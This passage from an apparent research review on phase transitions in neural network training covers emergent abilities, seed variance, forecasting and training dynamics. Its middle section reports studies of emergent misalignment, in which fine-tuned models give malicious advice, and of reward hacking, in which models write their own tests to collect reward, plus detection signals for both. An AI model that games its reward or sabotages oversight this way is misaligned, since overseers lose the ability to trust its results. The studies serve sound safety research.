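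The most quoted figure from Schaeffer and colleagues is that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, were reported under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They could rescore only the models whose outputs they could obtain, so the figure does not mean that 92 per cent of the jumps vanished under a different metric. They also wrote that nothing in their paper rules out genuine emergent abilities.

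A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the rise from 0.11 to 0.60 matters to anyone who uses the model. The objection is stronger against the claim that the rise is unpredictable, because if accuracy per token improves smoothly, a researcher can measure it in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones and calculate the exact-match score from the result.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

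Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they didn't think the metric fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, another question set. It used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is a squared error on the probabilities. Like accuracy, both stayed flat until the model's general training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

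For some tasks, a threshold follows from the task itself. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Changing the metric cannot enable a shallower network to solve it. This minimum limits what a network can compute, but it does not determine whether training will find the solution in a network that is deep enough.

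*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for jumps in several continuous measures and reports simultaneous changes in word length, vocabulary and the dispersion of the output. Simultaneous jumps are harder to attribute to the choice of any one metric, but these measures are related, so a single change in the model's text could move all of them. Such jumps also don't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

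### One prompt, ten seeds

Researchers can study the moment an ability appears more closely if they have many checkpoints from many runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. They tested the models on single prompts, such as a string of numbers followed by most of its repetition. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. They used binary search to find when that happened in each run, so they had to test only some of the checkpoints.

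In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing differed widely between seeds. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

"Abrupt" has a limited meaning here because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart for most of training. The softmax may also exaggerate the jump in probability, as it may with induction heads, so the loss on the same prompt would have been a stricter test. Within a single run, the model learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times, so a benchmark that averages over hundreds of prompts would give a more gradual curve.

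Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that limited the ability. They took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, leaving its weights unchanged. Inserting the 16 most influential patterns recovered most of the gain in probability. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already use the right patterns, but the network had not yet learned to produce them.

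This makes the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, and it requires the later checkpoint, so it explains the jump but can't predict it. The same bottleneck appeared in artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known. In one task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues steered its attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

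They suggest that larger models learn earlier because they have more attention heads, each of which searches for a useful pattern. More heads helped in both of their artificial tasks, but more layers did not always help. In a task where each output bit was the parity of 3 out of 16 input bits, one layer was enough, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. Model size combines quantities that can have opposite effects, so it is a poor control parameter for some abilities.

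### Two groups of runs

Differences between seeds can also create a jump across model sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As model size increased, more runs were in the successful group.

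Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the success rate rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Success rate | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises gradually with model size, but few individual runs score near it. The most common score jumps between the second and third sizes, even though nothing special happens between those sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. With other seeds, the jump would come at a different size, or the scores would go up and down.

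Zhao and colleagues found this pattern. The most common score jumped, while the success rate and the average score of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The one real threshold was at three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Most runs didn't succeed until the network was well above that size, so the size at which one series of models jumps can be much larger than the size the task requires.

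The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also found two groups of runs in a language model, the 0.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained it further, using 80 seeds for each mixture of data. When 10 per cent of the data came from MMLU, some runs scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight version scored about 25 per cent or more with every seed.

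These two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Knowledge of the subjects mattered less, since guessing is enough to reach 25 per cent. Learning to give valid answers may explain part of the jump that other researchers have seen on MMLU. Resetting two parts of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for independent training runs.

A finite system near a first-order transition shows two groups whose shares shift as a parameter changes. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the shares shift more sharply for, say, longer numbers, so a crossover in the success rate is equally possible.

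### Why most runs still look alike

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, came to a calmer conclusion. They added nine seeds to each of the five smallest Pythia models, for a total of 50 runs, and found that training was largely stable. On the four benchmarks where every size beat chance, only two runs stood out, both with 410 million weights. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

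Baherwani and colleagues appear to have used the same 50 runs, so the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged scores over whole benchmarks. When they compared individual answers, two models of the same size trained from different seeds agreed about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Models can therefore have similar total scores while getting different questions right.

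Their rule for finding unusual runs, which flags any run that scores more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, would also miss an even split. If five runs failed and five succeeded, all ten would lie about one standard deviation from the average, and the rule would flag none of them. Still, their plots show little spread between seeds on most benchmarks. Large differences between seeds seem specific to particular skills, and Zhao and colleagues similarly found a single group in the general training loss of their Qwen models.

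Evidence on whether larger models learn earlier is also mixed. They did in the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, but size made no significant difference in the induction-head law of Aoyama and colleagues. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work in which several circuits formed in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, whatever the model's size. These results may describe different events. Aoyama and colleagues timed the first rise in an attention score, whereas Baherwani and colleagues timed the point at which the right answer to a prompt overtook all others. A circuit could start forming at the same time in small and large models but take much longer in the small ones to become strong enough to produce the right answer. Nobody has yet measured both times in the same runs.

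### A smooth curve made of jumps

The total loss of a language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the model's size or the amount of data, even if individual abilities appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023, which Baherwani and colleagues summarise: a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the total loss is smooth because there are so many of them.

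A small sum shows how this works. Number the skills 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that skill k matters for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens. Skill 1 then matters for half of the tokens, skill 2 for a sixth and skill 3 for a twelfth, and all the shares add up to 1. Before the model learns a skill, its loss on those tokens is 1, and afterwards it is 0. If the model learns the skills in order, the loss that remains after n skills is

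1/(n + 1).

The total loss is 0.5 after a model has learned one skill, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. If the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its size, the total loss falls as a smooth power law as models grow. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the total loss by only about 0.0001, or one per cent of what remains, but it cuts the error on a test of that skill alone from 100 per cent to zero.

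Baherwani and colleagues observed the individual terms of such a sum in a parity task with 16 output bits. The loss on each bit fell at a different time. In the case they examined most closely, it fell as two attention heads together learned which input bits mattered. Because there were only 16 terms, the total loss still had visible plateaus and drops. Nguyen and Barbier's theory of wide networks also produces a power law from many small transitions, but in their theory the amount of data determines which features a network can learn.

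A smooth loss curve is not evidence that skills appear abruptly, because both abrupt and gradual skills can produce a smooth total. The curve also doesn't show which skill comes next, since swapping the names of skills 100 and 101 would leave every value of the total loss unchanged.

Some tasks need several skills, and Schaeffer and colleagues note in discussing the proposal that a larger network is more likely to have all of them. If a task needs five skills and a model has four, its score may still be close to zero. When the model learns the fifth, the score jumps, and that skill seems to explain the jump even if it was no harder to learn than the others.

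### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers usually forecast a score on a particular task by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results of existing models. They often include models that are already past the point where the ability appears. Such a curve can describe how the ability improves after that point, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted its appearance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the threshold using only models below it. They took small models that performed at chance on a task and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on examples of that task. When they plotted scores against the general training loss, the curve had an elbow, flat on one side and rising on the other. Fine-tuning moved the elbow towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further.

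The method uses this shift to look ahead:

1. Fine-tune several small models on different amounts of task data.
2. Find the elbow for each amount.
3. Fit a formula for how the elbow moves as the amount of data changes.
4. Use the formula to estimate where the elbow lies for models that get only a few examples in the prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute had passed the threshold. The GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights used about 13 times as much compute as the one with 13 billion, so a forecast from the smaller model would not have reached the larger one. Larger public models had already passed the threshold on all four benchmarks, so the researchers could check their predictions, but they also knew that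 a threshold existed.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict which training runs would turn out badly. They sorted checkpoints into five states according to simple statistics of the weights, and learned the states from small models. States learned from models with 31 to 160 million weights explained at least 96 per cent of the variation in the 410-million-weight model's final scores. But there were only ten runs, and the two failed ones account for most of that variation. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably, even though the two failed runs had left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell.

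Zhao and colleagues argue that when an ability splits runs into two groups, a forecast needs both the probability that a run succeeds and the score it gets if it does. Estimating this probability takes many runs at each model size. With 80 seeds and a true success rate of 20 per cent, the estimate would typically be off by four or five percentage points, and the error grows when a researcher extrapolates to larger models.

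### Naming an ability in advance

All these forecasts start with a test that someone has already chosen, and Snell and colleagues also need training examples for it. The forecasts therefore can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that the tasks in few-shot prompts are not explicit goals of training, and that we probably don't know the full range of tasks a model can perform.

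To predict an ability before it appears, theorists would have to work out from the training data which skills reduce the loss. They would then need to know the internal structure each skill requires, such as the minimum number of layers for the retrieval problem, and estimate how hard that structure is to learn. They can make such estimates for sparse parity and staircases because they know the target function. Baherwani and colleagues found that an attention pattern is harder to learn when the context is longer or when the pattern selects an intermediate share of the input, but they had written the correct pattern for their tasks themselves.

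The theory would also have to specify which combinations of skills a user would recognise as a new ability. This may be the hardest part, because a skill that matters for one token in ten thousand barely changes the loss, and its importance depends on what people later ask the model to do. If the outcome varies between seeds, even a complete theory would give only a probability. A developer who can afford to train only one large model might learn that an ability had a 60 per cent chance of appearing, but would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it had.

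## Abrupt behaviour changes in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The abrupt changes described so far have mostly been in skill. A model's behaviour can also change abruptly, when it uses skills it already has for a different purpose. Developers shape behaviour mostly late in training, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy.

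### A higher score and a worse result

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy for it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy, using networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the policies on the true reward.

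Larger networks did worse on the true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size and the behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues called these four cases phase transitions.

In one experiment, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars so that they never merged. For example, if one car joined 19 others on the highway, all 20 would travel at 20 metres per second. If it stopped instead, the other 19 could travel at 25, raising the average across all 20 cars to 23.75, but the stopped car would never complete its journey.

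The fifth case had no jump. Larger networks lowered a diabetic patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, but gave so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. A jump seems more likely when two strategies compete, as merging and stopping do, than when a policy can do slightly more of the same thing. But Pan and colleagues did not derive the network size at which any drop would occur, and a curve over network size alone cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover.

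Checking beforehand whether the proxy reward tracked the true reward would not have helped much, because the two were positively correlated in the environments Pan and colleagues tested, apart from the highway example, even for fully trained policies. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector rated a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic task, but only 45 per cent of the time in the epidemic task, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The epidemic task had only 13 policies, so its figure comes from 42 pairs of policies.

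### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, among other things. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak, because the model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

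Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. They used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds b aᵀ to it, where a and b are trainable lists of numbers. For an input x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the layer's output, so it can change that output only along the direction b. During training, the direction of the trained weights changed abruptly.

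That direction can serve as an order parameter for the weights, measured, for example, by the cosine of the angle between its current and final values. Behaviour needs a separate order parameter, such as the share of answers that a judge, usually another language model, labels misaligned. Arnold and Lörch (2025) asked how closely the changes in direction and behaviour coincide. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that they found behaviour changed well after the gradient's size peaked. Such a delay is possible because b's effect on the answers depends on its length as well as its direction. If b turns while it is still short, the answers may hardly change until it grows.

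Other evidence suggests gradual change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights, and some smaller ones, on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, which would have suggested two separate solutions with similar losses. The apparent differences shrank as they used more evaluation questions, and they found no clearly better solution.

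These findings are compatible with an abrupt change over time. Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss, and in some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. If the loss falls within a few steps, misalignment can vary smoothly with the loss and still jump when plotted against training time. The misalignment scores also average over many questions, which can hide jumps on single questions.

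### A feature that rises before the score

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's internal signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the signals into features, each with its own direction. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each of the top thousand, they added the feature's direction to the original model's signals, a technique called steering. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models.

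A plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. This would lower the fine-tuning loss by making bad advice more probable, but the character would also behave badly elsewhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

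The toxic persona feature may help a developer notice contaminated data before the model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The feature was already more active at 5 per cent, but misalignment scores rose above zero only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Each share was a separate fine-tuning run, so the result does not show how many training steps of warning the feature would give within a run.

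In these experiments, the rise in the feature's activity separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly. But Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly for its rise in nine of the misaligned models. Models they had trained to cheat on coding problems provided a better test. These models scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in them, and they showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

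Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning. The model's internal signals on a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. But the predictor had to learn from scores measured after fine-tuning, so it is more useful for predicting scores on further questions than for predicting the results of a new run.

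### When reward hacking takes over

Reward hacking, or cheating to get a high reward, may lead to broader misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that misalignment scores rose as a model learned to exploit its training environments. The point in training at which hacking becomes dominant therefore matters in practice.

A small calculation shows why it can take over suddenly. Suppose a policy has two options, an honest attempt that fails and a hack that earns a reward of 1. Let p be the probability of the hack, set by a softmax over two scores, and train only the difference between the scores. In suitable units of time, following the average gradient gives

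dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, the policy rarely hacks, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Starting at 0.01, p takes 108 time units to reach 0.5, but only 27 to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. Starting at 0.001, p takes about 1,013 units to reach 0.5, but the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes no longer than before, as in the linear networks.

In this example, the wait depends largely on the initial hacking rate. Real runs are less simple. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems. In most of them, the model could write its own version of the test that would check its code, and passing that test earned as much reward as solving the problem. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Models with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached onset later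 than models with a lower one, and onset also varied between repeated runs.

SimHack simulates the spread of hacking without training the model. For every problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each simulated step, it

1. draws some attempts from these probabilities,
2. rewards them as real training would,
3. changes the probabilities for all problems, because a hack learned on one problem can spread to others.

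Deng and colleagues fitted the strengths of these influences to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-weight model, without training the larger model on any of them:

| Basis of the forecast | Typical error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |
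| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The comparison somewhat favours the simulator. It uses five real runs to forecast the other five in the same set of ten, so when one half happens to be early, the other tends to be late. Predicting the average of all ten would roughly halve the error, to about 12 per cent. SimHack's forecasts are therefore about as accurate as can be measured with ten runs per set-up. Runs that never reached the onset also counted as reaching it at the last step, which makes some forecasts easier.

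Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to choose four orders in which to present the problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came on average 96.6 per cent later with these than with four standard orders. Presenting easy problems first or making more attempts per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hack, the chance that at least one does is 1.6 per cent with 16 attempts and 6.2 per cent with 64.

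SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems and a way to recognise the hack. Its influence strengths are fitted, and no theory yet derives them from the model or the reward.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a different warning signal, a score measured during training that rises before a model hacks frequently. On curves averaged over runs, the score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and the hacking rate reached a sustained 25 per cent near step 164. The score also helped predict future hacking among checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. But the 40-step lead between averaged curves does not show how reliably the score would warn of hacking in a single run.

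The onset of a change depends partly on how it is defined. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts reward hacking as started only when the proxy reward differs from a clean reward and shortcut behaviour is visible. It calculates the onset step for 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most frequent one. The choice of thresholds matters little for a sharp rise. In the two-option example, for instance, p passes a quarter at 103 time units and a half at 108. For a slow, noisy rise, different thresholds can give quite different onset steps. In the paper's experiments, models learned early to exploit a judge's preferences for tone or particular words, and later to praise their own answers.

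### A theory of stages

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with the regret G, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the policy's own. With n recorded episodes, a region of weights has free energy

F ≈ nG + λ ln n,

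where λ is the LLC, the measure of complexity introduced for the toy model of superposition. As with the polygons, a simpler but worse policy can have the lower free energy until n reaches a critical value. The proof of the formula requires, among other things, that no possible episode earns more than the best average reward from its starting point, which holds in deterministic environments that the network can solve perfectly.

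Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary training would also move through stages, with regret falling and the LLC rising at each jump. They tested this on a mouse looking for cheese in an open area of 11 by 11 squares. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much, with γ = 0.98. Training typically passed through three policies:

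| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The LLC rose quickly at each change of policy, as predicted. During the third stage it declined slowly while the policy stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues attribute this decline to training moving to simpler weights that produce the same behaviour.

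The formula also suggests when the second policy should disappear. In the table, the first change raises λ by 98 and the second raises it by 203, so the second policy has the lowest free energy at some n only if the first change removes at least about half as much regret as the second change does. When the cheese is in the corner, the second policy improves on the first only by wasting fewer moves against the walls. Ten wasted moves reduce the reward by 26 per cent at γ = 0.97 but by less than 10 per cent at γ = 0.99. The second policy should therefore appear later, or not at all, as γ approaches 1. As expected, every run skipped it at γ = 0.99 when the cheese was placed at random in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes.

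A smaller advantage also gives ordinary gradient descent a weaker push, so this agreement is not specific evidence for the Bayesian theory. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the posterior and training remains an open question here too.

### From the grid to a language model

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so a change in behaviour also changes the data it learns from next. To reuse an old episode, Elliott and colleagues multiply its regret by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio is a product over all the actions in the episode, so if each action is 10 per cent more probable under the new policy, the ratio is 2.6 after ten actions and nearly 14,000 after a hundred. For a language model, whose answers can be thousands of tokens long, a few episodes could dominate the estimate.

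Training also starts from a pretrained model, which is harder to describe than small random weights. Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers while training two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one with the usual safety training and one without. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. But when they fine-tuned two similar versions of GPT-4o on ready-made wrong answers, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the initial model matters more when it learns from its own answers. A theory would have to describe which behaviours a pretrained model already contains and how easily each training method can strengthen them.

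Measurements of behaviour are also coarse. Wang and colleagues based their main misalignment score on 44 questions, with a language model judging the answers. If malicious answers are rare, the score can stay at zero, just as a test of ability can when correct answers are rare. The choice of test situations can also hide a change. If the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse's second and third policies look equally good, and a tester would miss the change between them however many episodes they watched.

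## The unanswered theoretical questions

A researcher can calculate when the loss of a small linear network will drop, but nobody can do this from theory for a language model. Six unanswered questions account for much of this difference.

### Which limit turns a steep curve into a transition?

A steep curve is a phase transition only if it becomes singular as some quantity goes to a limit. To apply this definition to a realistic network, theorists would have to specify that quantity and which others must change with it. The exact results use different limits: the initial weights shrink to zero in linear networks, the number of input bits grows in sparse parity, and the numbers of weights and examples grow together in the perceptron.

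Even in the two-layer linear network, the result depends on how we take the limit. If we fix the training time and let the starting strength u₀ shrink to zero, the network learns nothing, whereas if we fix u₀ and let the training time go to infinity, it learns everything. The drop in the loss remains in the limit only if the training time grows in proportion to ln(1/u₀) as u₀ shrinks.

Width has a similar problem. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to make a network infinitely wide. If the output weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, the network becomes lazy, meaning its features never change. If they shrink as one over the width, the features do change. When a network groks because its features change late, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the jump disappears in the lazy limit but can survive in the other. A single network with 200 neurons could be widened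 in either way, so nothing about it shows which limit applies. Depth also has two limits, and transformers scaled toward one reach qualitatively different solutions from those scaled toward the other.

Finite-size tests like those of Bi and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they show whether a curve keeps getting steeper as size increases. But the researcher has to choose the size variable first. The prime modulus is an obvious choice for modular addition, but ordinary text has no counterpart, and a larger language model usually differs from a smaller one in width, depth and training data at once.

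Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. There may also be no single right limit. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) warns that the same phenomenon may allow "several incompatible idealizations".

### What plays the part of temperature?

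In a magnet, the temperature and the energies of the states determine how much time the system spends in each state. A similar theory of training needs a quantity that acts as the temperature for SGD, with the loss in place of the energy. The usual candidate is η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. This choice is supported by the fact that doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged. However, Simon and colleagues cite an argument that for optimizers like Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so the formula for the temperature would depend on the optimizer.

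A single temperature may not be enough to describe batch noise. Heat disturbs every part of a magnet equally, whereas batch noise varies with position and direction in weight space. By the escape law that Ersoy and Wiesner borrowed from chemistry, the rate of leaving a valley is roughly proportional to e^(−height/noise). Suppose two valleys of equal depth and width are separated by a barrier of height 1, and the noise level is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. The system then leaves the noisier valley about e⁵, or 150, times as often as the quieter one, and spends nearly all its time in the quieter one. At a single temperature, it would divide its time equally between them. A free energy that ignores the difference in noise could put a transition in the wrong place.

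Training may also end long before the weights reach any equilibrium. Farid points out that the learning rate and the data can change during a run, so the rule governing how the weights move changes too.

### Oscillations that a smooth theory misses

Much of the theory of plateaus replaces the steps of training with a smooth flow down the gradient. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that this can be misleading even without batch noise. Their evidence concerns the sharpness λ, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Near a minimum, the loss along that direction is about ½λx², and one step of gradient descent changes x to

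(1 − ηλ)x.

With η = 0.01 and λ = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x flips sign and shrinks. With λ = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the oscillation grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The stepwise rule has a bifurcation at λ = 2/η, where the resting state loses its stability, but the smooth flow has no such threshold.

Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small images, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. The networks kept learning in this regime, although the quadratic approximation predicts that the oscillations will grow without limit.

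The formula fails because the sharpness depends on the other weights. If the sharpness λ depends on a weight y, the loss is ½λ(y)x², and gradient descent pushes y towards lower sharpness with a force of −½λ′(y)x². As x flips sign, it averages about zero, but x² stays positive, so the oscillation keeps pushing the network towards flatter regions, where the oscillation shrinks again.

In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described the average path with a central flow, a smooth flow that follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, it closely matches whole training runs of realistic networks for several optimizers. A dynamical-systems theory of training is still possible, but it may need a different equation from the plain gradient flow that most theories of abrupt learning use. Once a network reaches the edge of stability, plain gradient flow can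 lead past saddles that the real run never reaches.

Central flows describe training without batch noise, and researchers have so far extended them to random batches only in specialised settings. There is also no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Real runs can oscillate in several directions at once. In Farid's small transformer, several curvatures were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, while the curvature along the step equalled 2/η. A curvature above 2/η is therefore not a reliable sign that training is about to diverge.

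### Can researchers find an order parameter without knowing the mechanism?

Physicists use symmetry to guide their choice of order parameter for a magnet. Without an outside field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so they look for a quantity that changes sign when the spins flip. A language model's ability to copy text has no obvious symmetry of this kind. Researchers found the usual measures of that ability by examining the internals of trained models. It is an open question whether a fixed procedure could find the right quantity from the network and its data alone.

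Neither the LLC nor the variance ratio that Bi and colleagues used requires a known mechanism, but each reduces the network to one number that doesn't show what changed. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a method that gives more detail. They choose a set of examples, called the probe set, and regularly record the loss on each one. They calculate how these losses vary together over a sliding window of recent steps. When a new ability starts to form, the losses on the examples that need it should begin to move together.

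The eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix measure the strength of separate patterns of variation. Four examples whose losses vary equally and independently could have the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the four losses move in step, the eigenvalues become 4, 0, 0 and 0. The variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, rises from 0 to 3. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many patterns are active, falls from 4 to 1. The strongest pattern also shows which examples have losses that vary together, which makes it a candidate for an order parameter.

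However, the method can detect only changes that affect the probe set. A probe set without repeated text would miss the formation of induction heads. In a post about the preprint, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, one of its authors acknowledges this problem and says it affects every interpretable method for detecting transitions. A small random sample is enough for modular addition, where all the examples require the same skill. For a large language model, someone has to choose examples that test particular abilities, which still requires naming those abilities in advance.

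### Is there a general warning signal?

For some transitions, theory provides a warning that doesn't depend on the details of the system. The standard example is

dx/dt = μ − x².

When μ is positive, there is a stable resting state at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. They meet at μ = 0 and then disappear. To see what happens just before that, write x = √μ + y, where y is a small disturbance. Substituting gives

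dy/dt = −2√μ y − y².

The last term is negligible for small y, so the disturbance dies away at the rate 2√μ. This rate falls to zero as μ does, an effect called critical slowing down. If weak random noise keeps disturbing the system, the fluctuations also grow, because their variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate:

| μ | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance, relative to μ = 1 |
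|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 115 | 100 |

An observer can measure slower recovery and larger fluctuations without knowing the equation. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) derives a related signal for networks of nodes and links that are about to gain or lose their giant connected component. Randomly chosen nodes monitor their local connections, and a strong rise in the network's susceptibility signals the coming transition, although the network's finite size makes the critical point itself hard to predict.

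Escape from a saddle need not be preceded by critical slowing down, in which the rate of recovery from small disturbances falls to zero. In dx/dt = μx − x³ with μ fixed at 1, a small x grows exponentially at about the same rate from the start of the plateau until just before the jump. There is no slowing because the control parameter, μ, does not change. Someone who knew which direction to measure could see x growing, but they would need to understand the mechanism to know the direction.

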